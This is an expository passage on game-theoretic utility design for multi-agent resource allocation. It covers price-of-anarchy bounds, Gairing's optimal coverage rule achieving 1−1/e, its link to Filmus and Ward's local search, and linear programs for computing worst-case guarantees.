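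Neither supplier wants to move. Supplier 1 would earn only 5 in the south. If supplier 2 moved north, it would have the same costs as supplier 1, and competition would reduce its profit to zero. But the best allocation has supplier 1 in the south and supplier 2 in the north, which gives a welfare of 14. The equilibrium achieves 9/14 of this, or about 64%.

Here the theorem applies to a market that nobody designed, and the guarantee holds even though the suppliers care only about profit. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) uses the theorem in the same way. It checks each condition for a model of competition in generative AI and shows that equilibria reach at least half of the optimum.

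### When welfare is not monotone

In the example above, building a facility costs nothing. With a fixed cost, an extra facility can reduce the welfare, and step 6 of the proof fails. As Liu and colleagues report, Vetta's bound then has an additional term:

W(a) ≥ ½ [W(a*) + Σ (V(a* ∪ a) − V(a* ∪ a_−i))].

Each term in the sum is what agent i's equilibrium action would add on top of all the optimal actions and the other agents' equilibrium actions. If welfare is monotone, these terms are at least zero and the bound is at least one half. Otherwise they can be negative, and the bound depends on the game.

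There is then no constant guarantee. Suppose that, in the original two-agent game, agent 1 is a sensor that costs 0.9 to run, whether it covers x or y. The same bad equilibrium has a welfare of 0.1 and the best allocation has 1.1, so the ratio is 1/11. The ratio approaches zero as the cost approaches 1. Vetta's bound is exact in this example. If agent 1 covered x in addition to the optimal actions, the only effect would be to lower welfare by its running cost, so the extra term is −0.9 and the bound is ½(1.1 − 0.9) = 0.1.

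### Smoothness and equilibria with randomising

Only step 2 of the proof uses the fact that a is an equilibrium. The later steps apply to any two allocations a and a*. Roughgarden turned this pattern into a general method. In the version for utilities, a game is (λ, μ)-smooth if

Σ U_i(a_i*, a_−i) ≥ λW(a*) − μW(a)

for every two allocations a and a*. If the utilities also sum to at most the welfare, every equilibrium satisfies W(a) ≥ λW(a*) − μW(a), so the price of anarchy is at least λ/(1+μ). Valid utility games with monotone welfare are (1, 1)-smooth, which gives one half, and the argument with curvature makes them (1, c)-smooth. The method is less useful for choosing utilities, since it assumes that they sum to at most the welfare.

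The inequality holds for every allocation, so it also holds on average when the allocation is random. This matters because some valid utility games, such as the Voronoi game on nine vertices, have only mixed equilibria, in which agents randomise independently. Vetta's original theorem covered mixed equilibria.

Smoothness extends the guarantee to coarse correlated equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a random draw determines all agents' actions together, and no agent expects to gain by committing in advance to one fixed action instead. Each agent i could commit to the optimal action a_i*, so its expected utility is at least what a_i* would give it on average. Averaging the other steps over the draw shows that expected welfare is at least half of the optimum.

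Such equilibria can arise from learning. Suppose agents repeat the same game, each using a "no-regret" algorithm, so that in the long run its average utility is at least what any single fixed action would have given it against the others' actual choices. The distribution of their joint actions over all rounds then approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In the long run, average welfare is at least half of the optimum, even if the agents never settle on one allocation. If each of the n agents could still have gained up to ε per round from a fixed action, the lower bound on average welfare falls only to ½(W(a*) − nε).

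Adding agents that behave arbitrarily to a valid utility game does not worsen the bound for the agents that minimise regret, according to earlier work by Blum and others that Chen and colleagues describe. The proof still works if we sum the inequalities over only the regret-minimising agents. If welfare is monotone, the group achieves at least half of what those agents could have achieved on their own.

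However, making agents care about the group does not improve the worst case. Chen and colleagues gave each agent a mixture of its own utility and the welfare, (1 − α_i)U_i + α_i W, and showed that the bound stays at exactly one half for any levels of altruism α_i between 0 and 1. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (2013) explains this by replacing W in the mixture with the agent's marginal contribution, which leaves the agent's incentives unchanged. The new utility lies between the marginal contribution and U_i, so it meets both of Vetta's conditions.

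### Agents with private information

So far, the agents have known which game they are playing. *The power of mediators* studies Bayesian games, in which each agent has a type that only it knows, such as its location or the tasks it can perform. The type determines the agent's possible actions, and all agents know the probabilities of the different types. The paper compares equilibria with the best allocation that someone who knew all the types could choose.

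If the types are independent, the price of anarchy is still one half for Bayes–Nash equilibria, the standard extension of Nash equilibria to games with private types. An agent's optimal action may depend on types it does not know, so in the proof the agent draws random types for the others and plays the action that would be optimal for those types. Because the types are independent, the drawn types have the same distribution as the real ones, and the steps of Vetta's proof hold on average.

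If the types are correlated, the guarantee falls in proportion to 1/√n as the number of agents n grows. In one example, each agent's type is a list of k numbers, and the lists are identical except in one randomly chosen position. Each agent picks a position and covers the item that its number there represents. The agents cover n different items if they all pick the position where their lists differ, but only one item if they all pick any other position. Each agent sees only its own list, so it can't tell where the lists differ. With k = √n, even agents that follow the best possible joint plan cover at most 2√n items on average, which is 2% of the optimum for 10,000 agents. The loss comes from missing information, so no choice of utilities could prevent it.

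The paper also introduces a mediator, who privately recommends an action to each agent. When the agents report their own types to the mediator and have no reason to lie or disobey, the guarantee for independent types remains one half. The guarantee can be lower if the mediator already knows the types. The paper proves a guarantee of about 0.32 for this case and gives an example with a ratio of about 0.44.

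In the example, there are n items to cover. Half of the n agents have low priority, and each can cover only one randomly selected item. The other half have high priority and can cover any item, and they take all the credit for an item they share with low-priority agents. The mediator pairs each high-priority agent with a low-priority one and recommends the same item to both, which makes the high-priority agent's work redundant. High-priority agents would expect the same credit from any other item, so they have no reason to disobey. If the mediator had to ask agents for their types, a low-priority agent could report a false item so that its partner would be sent there instead.

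If utilities equal marginal contributions, a mediator who knows the types can always lead the agents to the best allocation.

### Does the worst case tell us much?

Chen and colleagues note that critics have doubted the predictive power of the price of anarchy, partly because agents may be unable to find an equilibrium. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) make a broader case against the measure in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*. Much of their evidence comes from congestion games, in which agents minimise quantities such as travel time, but several of their arguments also apply to submodular games.

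One argument is that agents would rarely end up in the worst equilibria. Piliouras and colleagues examine standard examples that attain the worst ratio for congestion games with linear costs. In these examples, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the optimal outcome. They prove that these equilibria are unstable when agents continuously shift probability towards actions that perform better.

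The same is true of the bad equilibrium in the original two-agent game. Suppose agent 1 picks y with probability p and agent 2 picks x with probability q. The expected welfare is 1 + pq, and the bad equilibrium is at p = q = 0. When both probabilities are above zero, each agent gains by raising its own, and the agents move towards the best allocation.

Piliouras and colleagues argue that removing the ties makes little difference, because only a tiny share of starting points then leads to the bad equilibrium. Their geometric argument also applies to the version above with the private resource z, where at most a share ε of the starting points leads to the bad equilibrium under replicator dynamics, a standard model of gradual adjustment. But if the agents instead start from a random allocation and take turns making best responses, with a random agent moving first, they reach the bad equilibrium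 half of the time, however small ε is. The instability result is therefore much less reassuring for a designer whose agents use best-response dynamics.

Another problem is that adding the same constant to the welfare of every allocation changes the price of anarchy but no agent's incentives. For example, the sensor with a running cost of 0.9 pays this cost whatever it does. The cost doesn't change the agents' incentives, and the loss compared with the optimum is still 1, but the ratio falls from 1/2 to 1/11. If the group instead received a fixed 8 from elsewhere, the ratio would rise to 9/10. Piliouras and colleagues show that weighting each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead to it does not solve this problem. The price of anarchy is therefore informative only if zero welfare has a clear meaning, as it does when welfare counts covered cells.

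They also question coarse correlated equilibria, using a valid utility game with marginal-contribution utilities. In each round, two agents can each take one of two items worth 1, and can add a private bonus worth ε, less than ½, without giving anything up. They alternate between the items so that they never collide, but never take the bonus, so each receives 1 per round. An agent that committed to one item with its bonus would collide half of the time and average only ½ + ε. Neither agent therefore has any regret, although both make an obviously inferior choice in every round. The welfare is 2 out of a possible 2 + 2ε, so the guarantee of one half still holds. The example shows that "no regret" is a weak standard of rationality, but the learning algorithms that produce this behaviour are contrived, because the researchers programmed them to follow the cycle unless another agent departs from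 it.

These criticisms apply most strongly to the price of anarchy as a prediction. A designer can still use it as a guarantee, which holds even if the worst case is unlikely. But using it to choose between utilities is risky, because a rule can improve the worst case by removing equilibria that the agents would almost never reach, while lowering welfare at the equilibria they usually reach.

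## How can a different utility beat one half in coverage games?

Vetta's theorem guarantees one half for all utilities that meet its two conditions. In coverage games, the marginal-contribution and equal-share rules both meet them, and the curvature is 1, so the sharper bound is also one half. Yet the two rules led to different results in the two-agent game above. Finding the best rule for coverage games therefore requires an analysis that distinguishes between such rules.

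### Too little credit and too much

In the two-agent game, a credit of ½ for sharing a resource removes the bad equilibrium, because agent 2 joins agent 1 on x and agent 1 then moves to y. Agent 2's move does not immediately increase welfare, but it keeps x covered when agent 1 leaves.

Any f(2) strictly between 0 and 1 has this effect in that game, so the best value depends on other games. If f(2) is high, agents crowd onto the same resource. Suppose both agents use a resource x worth 1, and agent 1 could switch to an unused resource worth f(2). Agent 1 receives f(2) either way, so it may stay. Welfare is then 1 when it could be 1 + f(2), which gives a ratio of 1/(1 + f(2)).

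If f(2) is low, agents are too reluctant to move onto a resource that another agent is using, even when the other agent would then leave. Suppose agent 1 is on x and agent 2 is on y, each worth 1. Agent 1's only alternative is to take y and a private resource worth 1 − f(2). Agent 2's only alternative is to take x and a different private resource of the same value. An agent that switches alone receives f(2) for the shared resource and 1 − f(2) for the private one. This total of 1 equals what it already has, so neither agent gains by switching. If both switched, welfare would rise from 2 to 4 − 2f(2). The ratio of the current welfare to this higher welfare is 1/(2 − f(2)).

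Raising f(2) therefore helps in the swapping game but hurts in the crowding game. The swapping game has an equilibrium with 57% of the optimum when f(2) = ¼, and the crowding game has one when f(2) = ¾. At f(2) = ½, the ratio is 2/3 in both games. No rule can guarantee more than 2/3 for two agents, because at least one of these games always has an equilibrium with 2/3 of the optimum or less.

### Gairing's theorem

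Gairing (2010), in *Covering Games*, a set of slides on a result published the year before, extended this balance to any number of agents. For a rule f with f(1) = 1 that is never negative and never increases, the price of anarchy in coverage games with at most n agents is 1/W*, where

W* = 1 + max {j·f(j) − f(j+1) for j = 1, …, n−1; (n−1)·f(n)}.

The maximum, which Gairing calls χ, is the largest fraction by which the optimum's welfare can exceed the equilibrium's. For two agents, the terms are 1 − f(2), which corresponds to the swapping game, and f(2), which corresponds to the crowding game.

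Gairing proved that the price of anarchy is at least 1/(1 + χ), also assuming that the users of a resource together never receive more than its value. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) proved in *Multiagent Coverage Problems* that the bound is exact.

The proof starts like Vetta's. Let a be an equilibrium and a* an allocation with the highest welfare. No agent gains by switching alone to its action in a*, so

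Σ U_i(a) ≥ Σ U_i(a_i*, a_−i).

Vetta's proof then compares the utilities with the welfare. In a coverage game, we can instead compare the two sides one resource at a time. Take a resource worth 1 that has j users at the equilibrium. There are four cases:

- No agent uses the resource at the equilibrium, but at least one does in a*. It adds nothing to the left side and at least f(1) = 1 to the right.
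- At least one agent uses it in both allocations. That agent's credit, f(j), appears on both sides and cancels, so the left side exceeds the right by at most (j−1)·f(j).
- Agents use it in both allocations, but none of them are the same. The left side is j·f(j) and the right side is at least f(j+1), so the difference is at most j·f(j) − f(j+1).
- Agents use it only at the equilibrium. The difference is j·f(j).

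The left side's total is at least the right side's, so the value that a* covers and the equilibrium does not is at most the sum of the differences in the other three cases. When both allocations cover a resource, the difference is at most χ per unit of value, since (j−1)·f(j) is at most j·f(j) − f(j+1) if f does not increase. When only the equilibrium covers it, the difference is at most 1 + χ per unit, but the resource counts towards W(a) and not towards W(a*). Adding these bounds gives W(a*) ≤ (1 + χ)·W(a).

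Extending the two small games to more agents shows that the bound is exact. In the crowding game, n agents share a resource worth 1, and all but one of them could each take a different unused resource worth f(n). Each of those agents receives f(n) whether it stays or leaves, and the ratio is 1/(1 + (n−1)·f(n)).

The swapping game has j+1 agents and j+1 shared resources worth 1 each. At the equilibrium, each agent uses all the shared resources except one, a different one for each agent, so every shared resource has j users. Each agent could instead use only the shared resource it is missing and a private resource worth j·f(j) − f(j+1). It receives j·f(j) either way. If all the agents switched, they would cover every shared resource and all the private ones, so the ratio is 1/(1 + j·f(j) − f(j+1)). The two-agent version is the case j = 1.

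Ramaswamy and colleagues study a different kind of game, in which each agent picks a single resource. They limit how many agents can use the same resource, but not the total number of agents. Their worst cases include a chain of agents that grows without end, and the formula is the same. Limiting each agent to a single resource therefore does not improve the guarantee if the number of agents is unlimited.

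### Finding the best rule

With three agents, the terms are 1 − f(2), 2f(2) − f(3) and 2f(3). The designer wants the largest of them to be as small as possible. Raising f(2) lowers the first term but raises the second, and raising f(3) lowers the second but raises the third. The best choice makes all three equal. If χ is their common value, the first term gives f(2) = 1 − χ and the third gives f(3) = χ/2. Substituting these into the second gives 2(1 − χ) − χ/2 = χ, so χ = 4/7. The optimal rule is therefore (1, 3/7, 2/7), and it guarantees 1/(1 + 4/7) = 7/11 of the optimum.

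| Rule for three agents | f(1), f(2), f(3) | 1 − f(2) | 2f(2) − f(3) | 2f(3) | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Equal share | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| Optimal | 1, 3/7, 2/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 7/11 |

The marginal-contribution rule does badly only in the first term. Agents never crowd under this rule, but they also never move onto a resource that another agent is using. The equal-share rule has the opposite weakness, because it can leave agents crowded together. If three agents share a resource worth 1, each receives 1/3, and two of them may stay there even if each could cover an unused resource worth 1/3. The welfare is then 1 instead of 5/3. The optimal rule gives sharing agents less than an equal share. In this example each would receive 2/7, so an agent would leave for any unused resource worth more than that.

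For more agents, the designer again sets every term equal to χ. This gives f(j+1) = j·f(j) − χ, and repeated substitution from f(1) = 1 gives

f(j) = (j−1)! · (1 − χ · (1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/(j−1)!)).

The last term, (n−1)·f(n) = χ, then determines χ:

1/χ = 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/(n−1)! + 1/((n−1)·(n−1)!).

For n = 3, the right side is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 7/4, which again gives χ = 4/7. For n = 4, the optimal rule is (1, 13/31, 8/31, 6/31), and the guarantee is 31/49.

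Ramaswamy and colleagues note that the optimal rule is unique. Working backwards from the last term shows why. If no term exceeds χ, then f(n) is at most χ/(n−1), f(n−1) is at most (χ + f(n))/(n−1), and so on down to f(1), which is at most χ times the sum on the right side above. Since f(1) = 1, χ cannot be smaller than the value given there, and it equals that value only if every term is exactly χ.

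Neither this argument nor the crowding and swapping games require that f never increases. Paccagnan and Marden derived a price-of-anarchy formula that covers increasing rules and rules that hand out more than a resource is worth. When they optimised it numerically, they found the same best rule.

### When the number of agents is unlimited

As n grows, the sum 1/1! + 1/2! + 1/3! + … approaches e − 1, about 1.718, so χ approaches 1/(e − 1), about 0.582. The rule becomes

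f(j) = (j−1)! · (e − (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/(j−1)!)) / (e − 1).

Its first five values are 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180 and 0.139. The guarantee is

1/(1 + 1/(e − 1)) = (e − 1)/e = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632.

A smaller χ would not work. As j grew, the expression in brackets in the general formula would stay above some positive number, while the factorial in front of it would grow without limit. The credit for sharing a resource would therefore also grow without limit, and agents would crowd onto the same resources.

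Under the unlimited rule, the j users of a resource together receive a fraction j·f(j) = χ + f(j+1) of its value. This is about 84% for two users and 76% for three, and it falls towards 58% as more agents join. Under the equal-share rule, the users always receive 100% in total, which is why large crowds are more of a problem under that rule.

| Most agents possible | Optimal rule | Equal share | Marginal contribution |
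|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.600 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.633 | 0.571 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.632 | 0.526 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 0.632 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Equal share is optimal for two agents, but its guarantee for n agents is n/(2n − 1), which falls towards one half as n grows. The optimal guarantee hardly changes after four agents. A designer who does not know how many agents there will be can use the unlimited rule, which guarantees 0.632 for any number of agents. Knowing n would raise the guarantee by at most about 3.5 percentage points, which happens when there are two agents.

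The common-interest utility has the same equilibria as marginal contributions, so Gairing's rule also has a better guarantee than the common-interest utility, even though agents that follow the rule need only local information. The rule does less well on the quality of the best equilibrium.

Paccagnan and Marden found some evidence, in a simulated data network, that Gairing's rule also gives better typical results than equal share, which its higher guarantee does not ensure. They placed 100 small storage stations and 1,000 data items at random on a grid. Each station could store five items from those that users requested nearby, and a few items were much more popular than the rest. The welfare was the total rate of requests that the stations could serve, with each item counted once. In 100,000 random networks, agents making best responses served more requests under Gairing's rule than under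 equal share, both on average and in the worst cases. They could not compute the optimum for networks this large, so they compared the welfare with the total rate of all requests. The results therefore do not show how close either rule came to the best possible allocation.

### One game that defeats every rule

The crowding and swapping games depend on f, so each rule has its own bad games. Gairing also gives games that are equally bad for every rule. The smallest has three agents and three resources, x, y and z, each worth 1. Agent 1 must take x, agent 2 can take x or y, and agent 3 can take y or z.

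Suppose agents 1 and 2 are on x and agent 3 is on y. Agent 2 receives f(2) and would still receive f(2) if it moved to y, because it would share y with agent 3. Agent 3 receives f(1) and would also receive f(1) at z, so this is an equilibrium for any f. The agents cover two resources, but they could cover all three if agent 2 took y and agent 3 took z.

The larger games are shaped like trees. Each point in the tree is a resource worth 1, and each line between two points is an agent that can take either end. One extra agent must take the top point. With at most three users per resource, the top point has two points below it, each of those has two more, and each of those four has one.

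At the bad equilibrium, every agent takes the upper end of its line. The top point has three users, the points on the next level have two each, the points on the third level have one each, and the points at the bottom have none. If one agent moved down a level, its new point would have as many users as its old point had before the move, so the agent would receive the same credit under any rule. The agents cover 7 of the 11 points, but they would cover all 11 if they all moved down.

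This ratio of 7/11 is the guarantee of the optimal rule for n = 3. Larger trees match the optimal guarantee in the same way, and their ratios fall towards 1 − 1/e, so no rule based on the number of users can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e when that number is unlimited.

All the agents in these trees are indifferent between their two options, and we have seen that equilibria with ties can be fragile. We can remove the ties by making each level worth slightly less than the one above. Every agent then strictly prefers the upper end as long as the credits are positive, and the ratio barely changes.

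### The match with the limits of computation

The greedy algorithm for maximum coverage also guarantees 1 − 1/e. Maximum coverage is a coverage game in which k agents all choose from the same collection of sets of points. Feige proved in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998) that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 1 − 1/e + ε for any positive ε unless P = NP.

Feige's proof turns a logical formula into a coverage problem. If some choice of truth values satisfies the formula, k sets cover every point without overlapping. If every choice leaves a sizeable fraction of the formula's conditions unsatisfied, the sets overlap roughly as random sets would. Each random set covers 1/k of the points, so k of them miss about (1 − 1/k)^k of the points, which approaches 1/e as k grows. An algorithm that could reliably achieve more than 1 − 1/e of the maximum possible coverage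 would distinguish the two kinds of formula, which is NP-hard.

Feige's theorem limits what utility design can do in practice. Suppose a rule guaranteed more than 1 − 1/e for any number of agents, and the agents could always find an equilibrium in polynomial time. Simulating them would then give an algorithm that the theorem rules out unless P = NP.

Feige's theorem does not by itself imply Gairing's limit, because a rule could in principle have excellent equilibria that are hard to compute. Gairing's trees exclude this possibility for rules based on the number of users, without any assumption about P and NP. Feige's theorem is also consistent with the higher guarantees for small n. With three agents, for example, a computer can find the optimum in polynomial time by checking every combination of three sets.

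Gairing's guarantee also covers games in which the agents have different menus, where a simple greedy algorithm no longer reaches 1 − 1/e. *The Power of Local Search* (Filmus and Ward, 2012) shows this with an example very close to the two-agent game. Greedy first gives agent 1 the resource x, which comes with a tiny bonus. Agent 2 can then only duplicate x or take another tiny bonus, so it takes the bonus, and the result is barely more than half of the optimum. Before this paper, the known algorithm that reached 1 − 1/e for constraints of this kind found a fractional solution and then rounded it, a much more complicated procedure.

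### Local search with a substitute objective

Filmus and Ward studied local search, not games. A local search algorithm starts with any permitted solution and makes small changes that improve the objective until no such change is left. If each change replaces one agent's action and the objective is W, the search stops exactly at the equilibria of the common-interest utility, and the guarantee is one half.

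Filmus and Ward show that changing several actions at once hardly helps. In some problems with n agents, a search that can change up to k actions at a time stops at (n−1)/(2n−1−k) of the optimum. For 100 agents and five simultaneous changes, this is 51%.

One solution still makes a single change at a time but uses a different objective, which gives extra weight to elements that the current solution covers more than once. These elements will still be covered after the next change, so the search has more freedom to improve. If the extra weight is too small, the search stops at the same poor solutions as before. If it is too large, the search duplicates coverage instead of covering new elements.

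In the two-agent game, the substitute objective counts a resource as 1 if one agent uses it and as 1½ if both do. Agent 2's move to x from the bad equilibrium raises the substitute from 1 to 1½, and agent 1's move to y then raises it to 2. The welfare W stays at 1 after the first move and rises to 2 after the second. A search guided by W stops before the first move because that move doesn't increase W.

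The extra weights that Filmus and Ward derive are Gairing's credits. In their notation, β_i is the increase in an element's weight when its number of covering sets goes from i to i+1, and

β_i = i·β_(i−1) − 1/e[n],

where e[n] is a number slightly larger than e that approaches it as n grows. Dividing every β by β_0 turns this into f(j+1) = j·f(j) − χ, the recurrence for the optimal rule. For n = 3, an element counts as 1, 10/7 or 12/7 when one, two or three sets cover it, and the increments are 1, 3/7 and 2/7. The guarantee, 1 − 1/e[n], is again 2/3 for n = 2 and 7/11 for n = 3. Filmus and Ward do not list Gairing's paper among their references. They took the idea of rewarding redundancy from earlier algorithms for logical satisfiability, which give extra weight to conditions that more than one variable satisfies.

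The two results match because the substitute objective is, up to a constant factor, Rosenthal's potential for Gairing's rule. Agents that improve their own utilities therefore carry out the local search without computing the objective, and the search stops at a pure equilibrium. Here, choosing a utility rule is the same problem as choosing a substitute objective.

Local search also applies beyond games in which each agent picks one action. Filmus and Ward's algorithm works for all matroid constraints, a broad class of limits on which sets an algorithm may choose together, such as one set from each agent's menu. *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2012) extends the method from coverage to all monotone submodular functions.

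The substitute objective is easier to compute in a coverage problem, where it depends only on how many sets cover each element. For a general submodular function, computing the corresponding objective exactly can take exponential time, so the extended algorithm relies on random samples. *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization* (2024) avoids the sampling with a simpler substitute and still guarantees 1 − 1/e − ε for any positive ε. The number of times its algorithm evaluates the welfare function grows roughly in proportion to the number of available elements times the maximum number of elements it may choose.

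In coverage games, each resource is either covered or not, so setting a few terms equal was enough to find the best rule. When additional users of a resource still add some welfare, as in the vehicle-target problem, there are more terms to balance, and a linear program can balance them.

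## How does a linear program find the best utilities?

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear expression whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Standard software can solve programs with thousands of variables. Gairing's search for the best coverage rule was a small linear program, because the terms he balanced are linear in the credits f(j). The first part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, by Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, gives a linear program that finds the best rule for any welfare basis w, as long as a resource in use always yields some welfare.

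### Why smoothness is a poor guide for a designer

Roughgarden's smoothness method, described above, guarantees λ/(1+μ) if the utilities sum to at most the welfare W and Σ U_i(a_i*, a_−i) ≥ λW(a*) − μW(a) for every two allocations a and a*. Paccagnan and Marden prove that equal share always has the best smoothness bound. Raising the utilities increases the left side of the inequality without changing the right side, so the bound can only improve until the utilities sum to exactly W, and equal share is the only rule under which they always do.

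In coverage games with any number of agents, equal share has a smoothness bound of 1/2, so no rule has a better smoothness bound. Yet Gairing's rule guarantees 1 − 1/e.

The gap already appears with three agents. In a coverage game, λ is at most f(1), the credit for taking an unused resource of value 1, and λ − μ is at most f(3), the credit for joining two agents on a resource that counts once in both allocations. The best smoothness bound is therefore f(1)/(1 + f(1) − f(3)).

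| Rule for three agents | f(1), f(2), f(3) | Best smoothness bound | True guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Optimal | 1, 3/7, 2/7 | 7/12 | 7/11 |
| Equal share, halved | 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 | 3/8 | 3/5 |

The smoothness bound wrongly ranks equal share above the optimal rule. Its proof replaces W(a) with the sum of the utilities, which loses nothing under equal share. Under the optimal rule, three agents on a resource together receive only 6/7 of its value, and the proof discards the rest. The bound also depends on the arbitrary scale of the utilities. In the last row, halving every credit lowers the bound from 3/5 to 3/8, even though it changes no agent's preferences and therefore no equilibrium.

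### From infinitely many games to a short list of numbers

The price of anarchy of a rule f is defined over infinitely many games, so the first step is to describe them all with a limited set of numbers.

Let E be the worst equilibrium of a game and O its best allocation, so agent i takes action E_i in E and O_i in O. We can delete all the agents' other actions. E is still an equilibrium, because the agents have fewer alternatives, and O is still possible. The smaller game has a ratio at least as bad as the original and belongs to the same class, so the lowest ratio over the class does not change if we consider only these smaller games.

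We can also multiply all resource values by the same constant so that W(E) = 1. This requires W(E) to be positive, which it is whenever f(1) is positive, because if W(E) were zero, some agent could gain by taking a valuable resource that nobody was using. With W(E) fixed at 1, finding the lowest ratio means finding the largest possible W(O).

E is an equilibrium if U_i(E) ≥ U_i(O_i, E_−i) for each of the n agents. Paccagnan and Marden replace these n conditions with their sum:

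Σ U_i(E) ≥ Σ U_i(O_i, E_−i).

This sum is a weaker requirement, but it has a large advantage. To evaluate it, we need to know only the value of each resource and three counts, for which we now use the letters a, x and b:

- a is the number of agents that use the resource only in E;
- x is the number that use it in both E and O;
- b is the number that use it only in O.

The resource has a + x users in E and b + x users in O, so if its value is 1, it contributes w(a+x) to W(E) and w(b+x) to W(O). When an agent switches alone from E_i to O_i, a resource it uses in both allocations still has a + x users, so the agent's credit there stays the same. A resource it newly joins has a + x + 1 users. A resource of value 1 therefore contributes a·f(a+x) − b·f(a+x+1) to the left side minus the right side of the summed condition.

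Let θ(a, x, b) be the total value of all resources with the counts a, x and b. The largest possible W(O) is then the solution of this linear program:

maximise Σ w(b+x) · θ(a, x, b)

subject to Σ [a·f(a+x) − b·f(a+x+1)] · θ(a, x, b) ≥ 0,

Σ w(a+x) · θ(a, x, b) = 1,

and every θ(a, x, b) ≥ 0.

The sums run over all counts with 1 ≤ a + x + b ≤ n, and w(0), f(0) and f(n+1) are set to zero. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by the maximum. The unknowns are the values θ, while w and f are given. For ten agents there are 285 unknowns, even if the game has millions of resources.

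For example, in the two-agent coverage game from the beginning, the bad equilibrium E has agent 1 on x and agent 2 on nothing, and the best allocation O has agent 1 on y and agent 2 on x. Resource x has the counts (1, 0, 1) because agent 1 uses it only in E and agent 2 uses it only in O. Resource y has the counts (0, 0, 1). Both resources are worth 1, so W(E) = 1 and W(O) = 2. The summed condition is [f(1) − f(2)] − f(1) ≥ 0, or f(2) ≤ 0, which is exactly when the bad allocation is stable.

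### Why adding up the conditions loses nothing

The summed condition could in principle admit allocations that are not equilibria, because one agent's loss from switching can offset another agent's gain. In the same game with f(2) = ½, if the value of y is lowered to ½, agent 2 would gain ½ by joining agent 1 on x, so E is not an equilibrium. But agent 1 would lose ½ by moving to y, so the two amounts cancel and the program accepts these values, with W(E) = 1 and W(O) = 1½, a ratio of 2/3.

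A different game with the same θ does have an equilibrium with this ratio. It splits x into two resources worth ½ each and y into two resources worth ¼ each. In E, each agent takes one half of x and receives ½. In O, each agent takes the half of x that the other took in E, plus its own half of y. An agent that switched alone from E to its choice in O would still receive ½, with ¼ from the shared resource and ¼ from the unused one. Neither agent gains by switching, so E is now an equilibrium. This is the swapping game from the previous section, at half the scale.

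Paccagnan and Marden do the same for any solution of the program. For each combination of counts, they divide the value θ(a, x, b) equally among n resources arranged in a ring. In E, agent 1 takes a + x neighbouring resources, agent 2 takes the same pattern moved one place along the ring, and so on. In O, each agent takes b + x neighbouring resources, of which x are also in its equilibrium action. Every resource then has the right counts, and every agent faces the same situation. Each agent's loss from switching is 1/n of the total loss, so no agent can gain by switching if the total is not negative.

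Every solution of the program corresponds to an actual game with an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy the program gives is exact. The solution also contains a worst-case game, which researchers previously had to invent for each problem.

The result depends on the overlap x. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, compare their method with an earlier linear program by Vittorio Bilò that tracks only the number of users in each of the two allocations. They test both on congestion games with two agents, in which the delay on a resource grows linearly with its number of users. Bilò's program shows that the total delay at an equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the optimum, but the exact worst-case ratio is 2.

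### The dual program

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the original. When the original has a finite solution, both have the same optimal value. The program above has two constraints apart from the signs of θ, so its dual has only two unknowns. The usual letters for them are again λ and μ, although they are not the numbers from the smoothness condition:

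minimise μ

subject to w(b+x) − μ·w(a+x) + λ·[a·f(a+x) − b·f(a+x+1)] ≤ 0 for all counts (a, x, b),

and λ ≥ 0.

The price of anarchy is 1/μ for the smallest possible μ.

Any pair λ, μ that satisfies these constraints proves a guarantee. Multiply each constraint by the total value θ(a, x, b) of the resources with those counts, and add them all up. The result is

W(O) − μW(E) + λ·[Σ U_i(E) − Σ U_i(O_i, E_−i)] ≤ 0.

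If E is an equilibrium, the expression in square brackets is at least zero, so W(O) ≤ μW(E). The proof of Gairing's theorem in the previous section compared utilities one resource at a time in the same way, with λ = 1 and μ = 1 + χ. The two programs have the same optimal value, so there is always a game that attains the best bound this kind of proof can give, and no other kind of proof could improve the guarantee.

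Many of the constraints are redundant. Fix the number of users in E at j and the number in O at l. The constraint then becomes

μ·w(j) ≥ w(l) + λ·[j·f(j) − l·f(j+1) + x·(f(j+1) − f(j))].

The right side changes at a constant rate as the overlap x changes, so it is largest at one end of the range. The worst case is the smallest possible overlap if f(j+1) is below f(j), and the largest if it is above. Paccagnan and Marden therefore need only the counts in which a, x or b is zero, or in which each of the n agents uses the resource in at least one of the two allocations. This leaves 2n² + 1 constraints, so for 100 agents the number falls from 176,850 to 20,001.

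With only two unknowns, we can picture each constraint as a straight line in a plane, with the points on one side ruled out. The best point normally lies where two lines cross. Chandan and colleagues use this to build a worst-case game with at most two kinds of resources, each arranged in its own ring. The swapping game has this structure too, with one kind of resource that both agents want and another that is private.

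### Making the utility rule an unknown

So far, f has been given. To find the best f, the designer can treat the credits f(1), …, f(n) as further unknowns in the dual. The constraints then contain products such as λ·f(2), so the program is no longer linear. But multiplying every credit by the same positive number changes no equilibrium. We can therefore treat λ·f as the new rule and call it f again, which removes λ:

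minimise μ

subject to w(b+x) − μ·w(a+x) + a·f(a+x) − b·f(a+x+1) ≤ 0 for all counts (a, x, b).

This design program is linear, with n + 1 unknowns and the same 2n² + 1 constraints. Its solution gives a rule f with the highest possible price of anarchy, which equals 1/μ. The constraint for (0, 0, 1) is f(1) ≥ w(1), so every rule the program produces rewards an agent for taking an unused resource.

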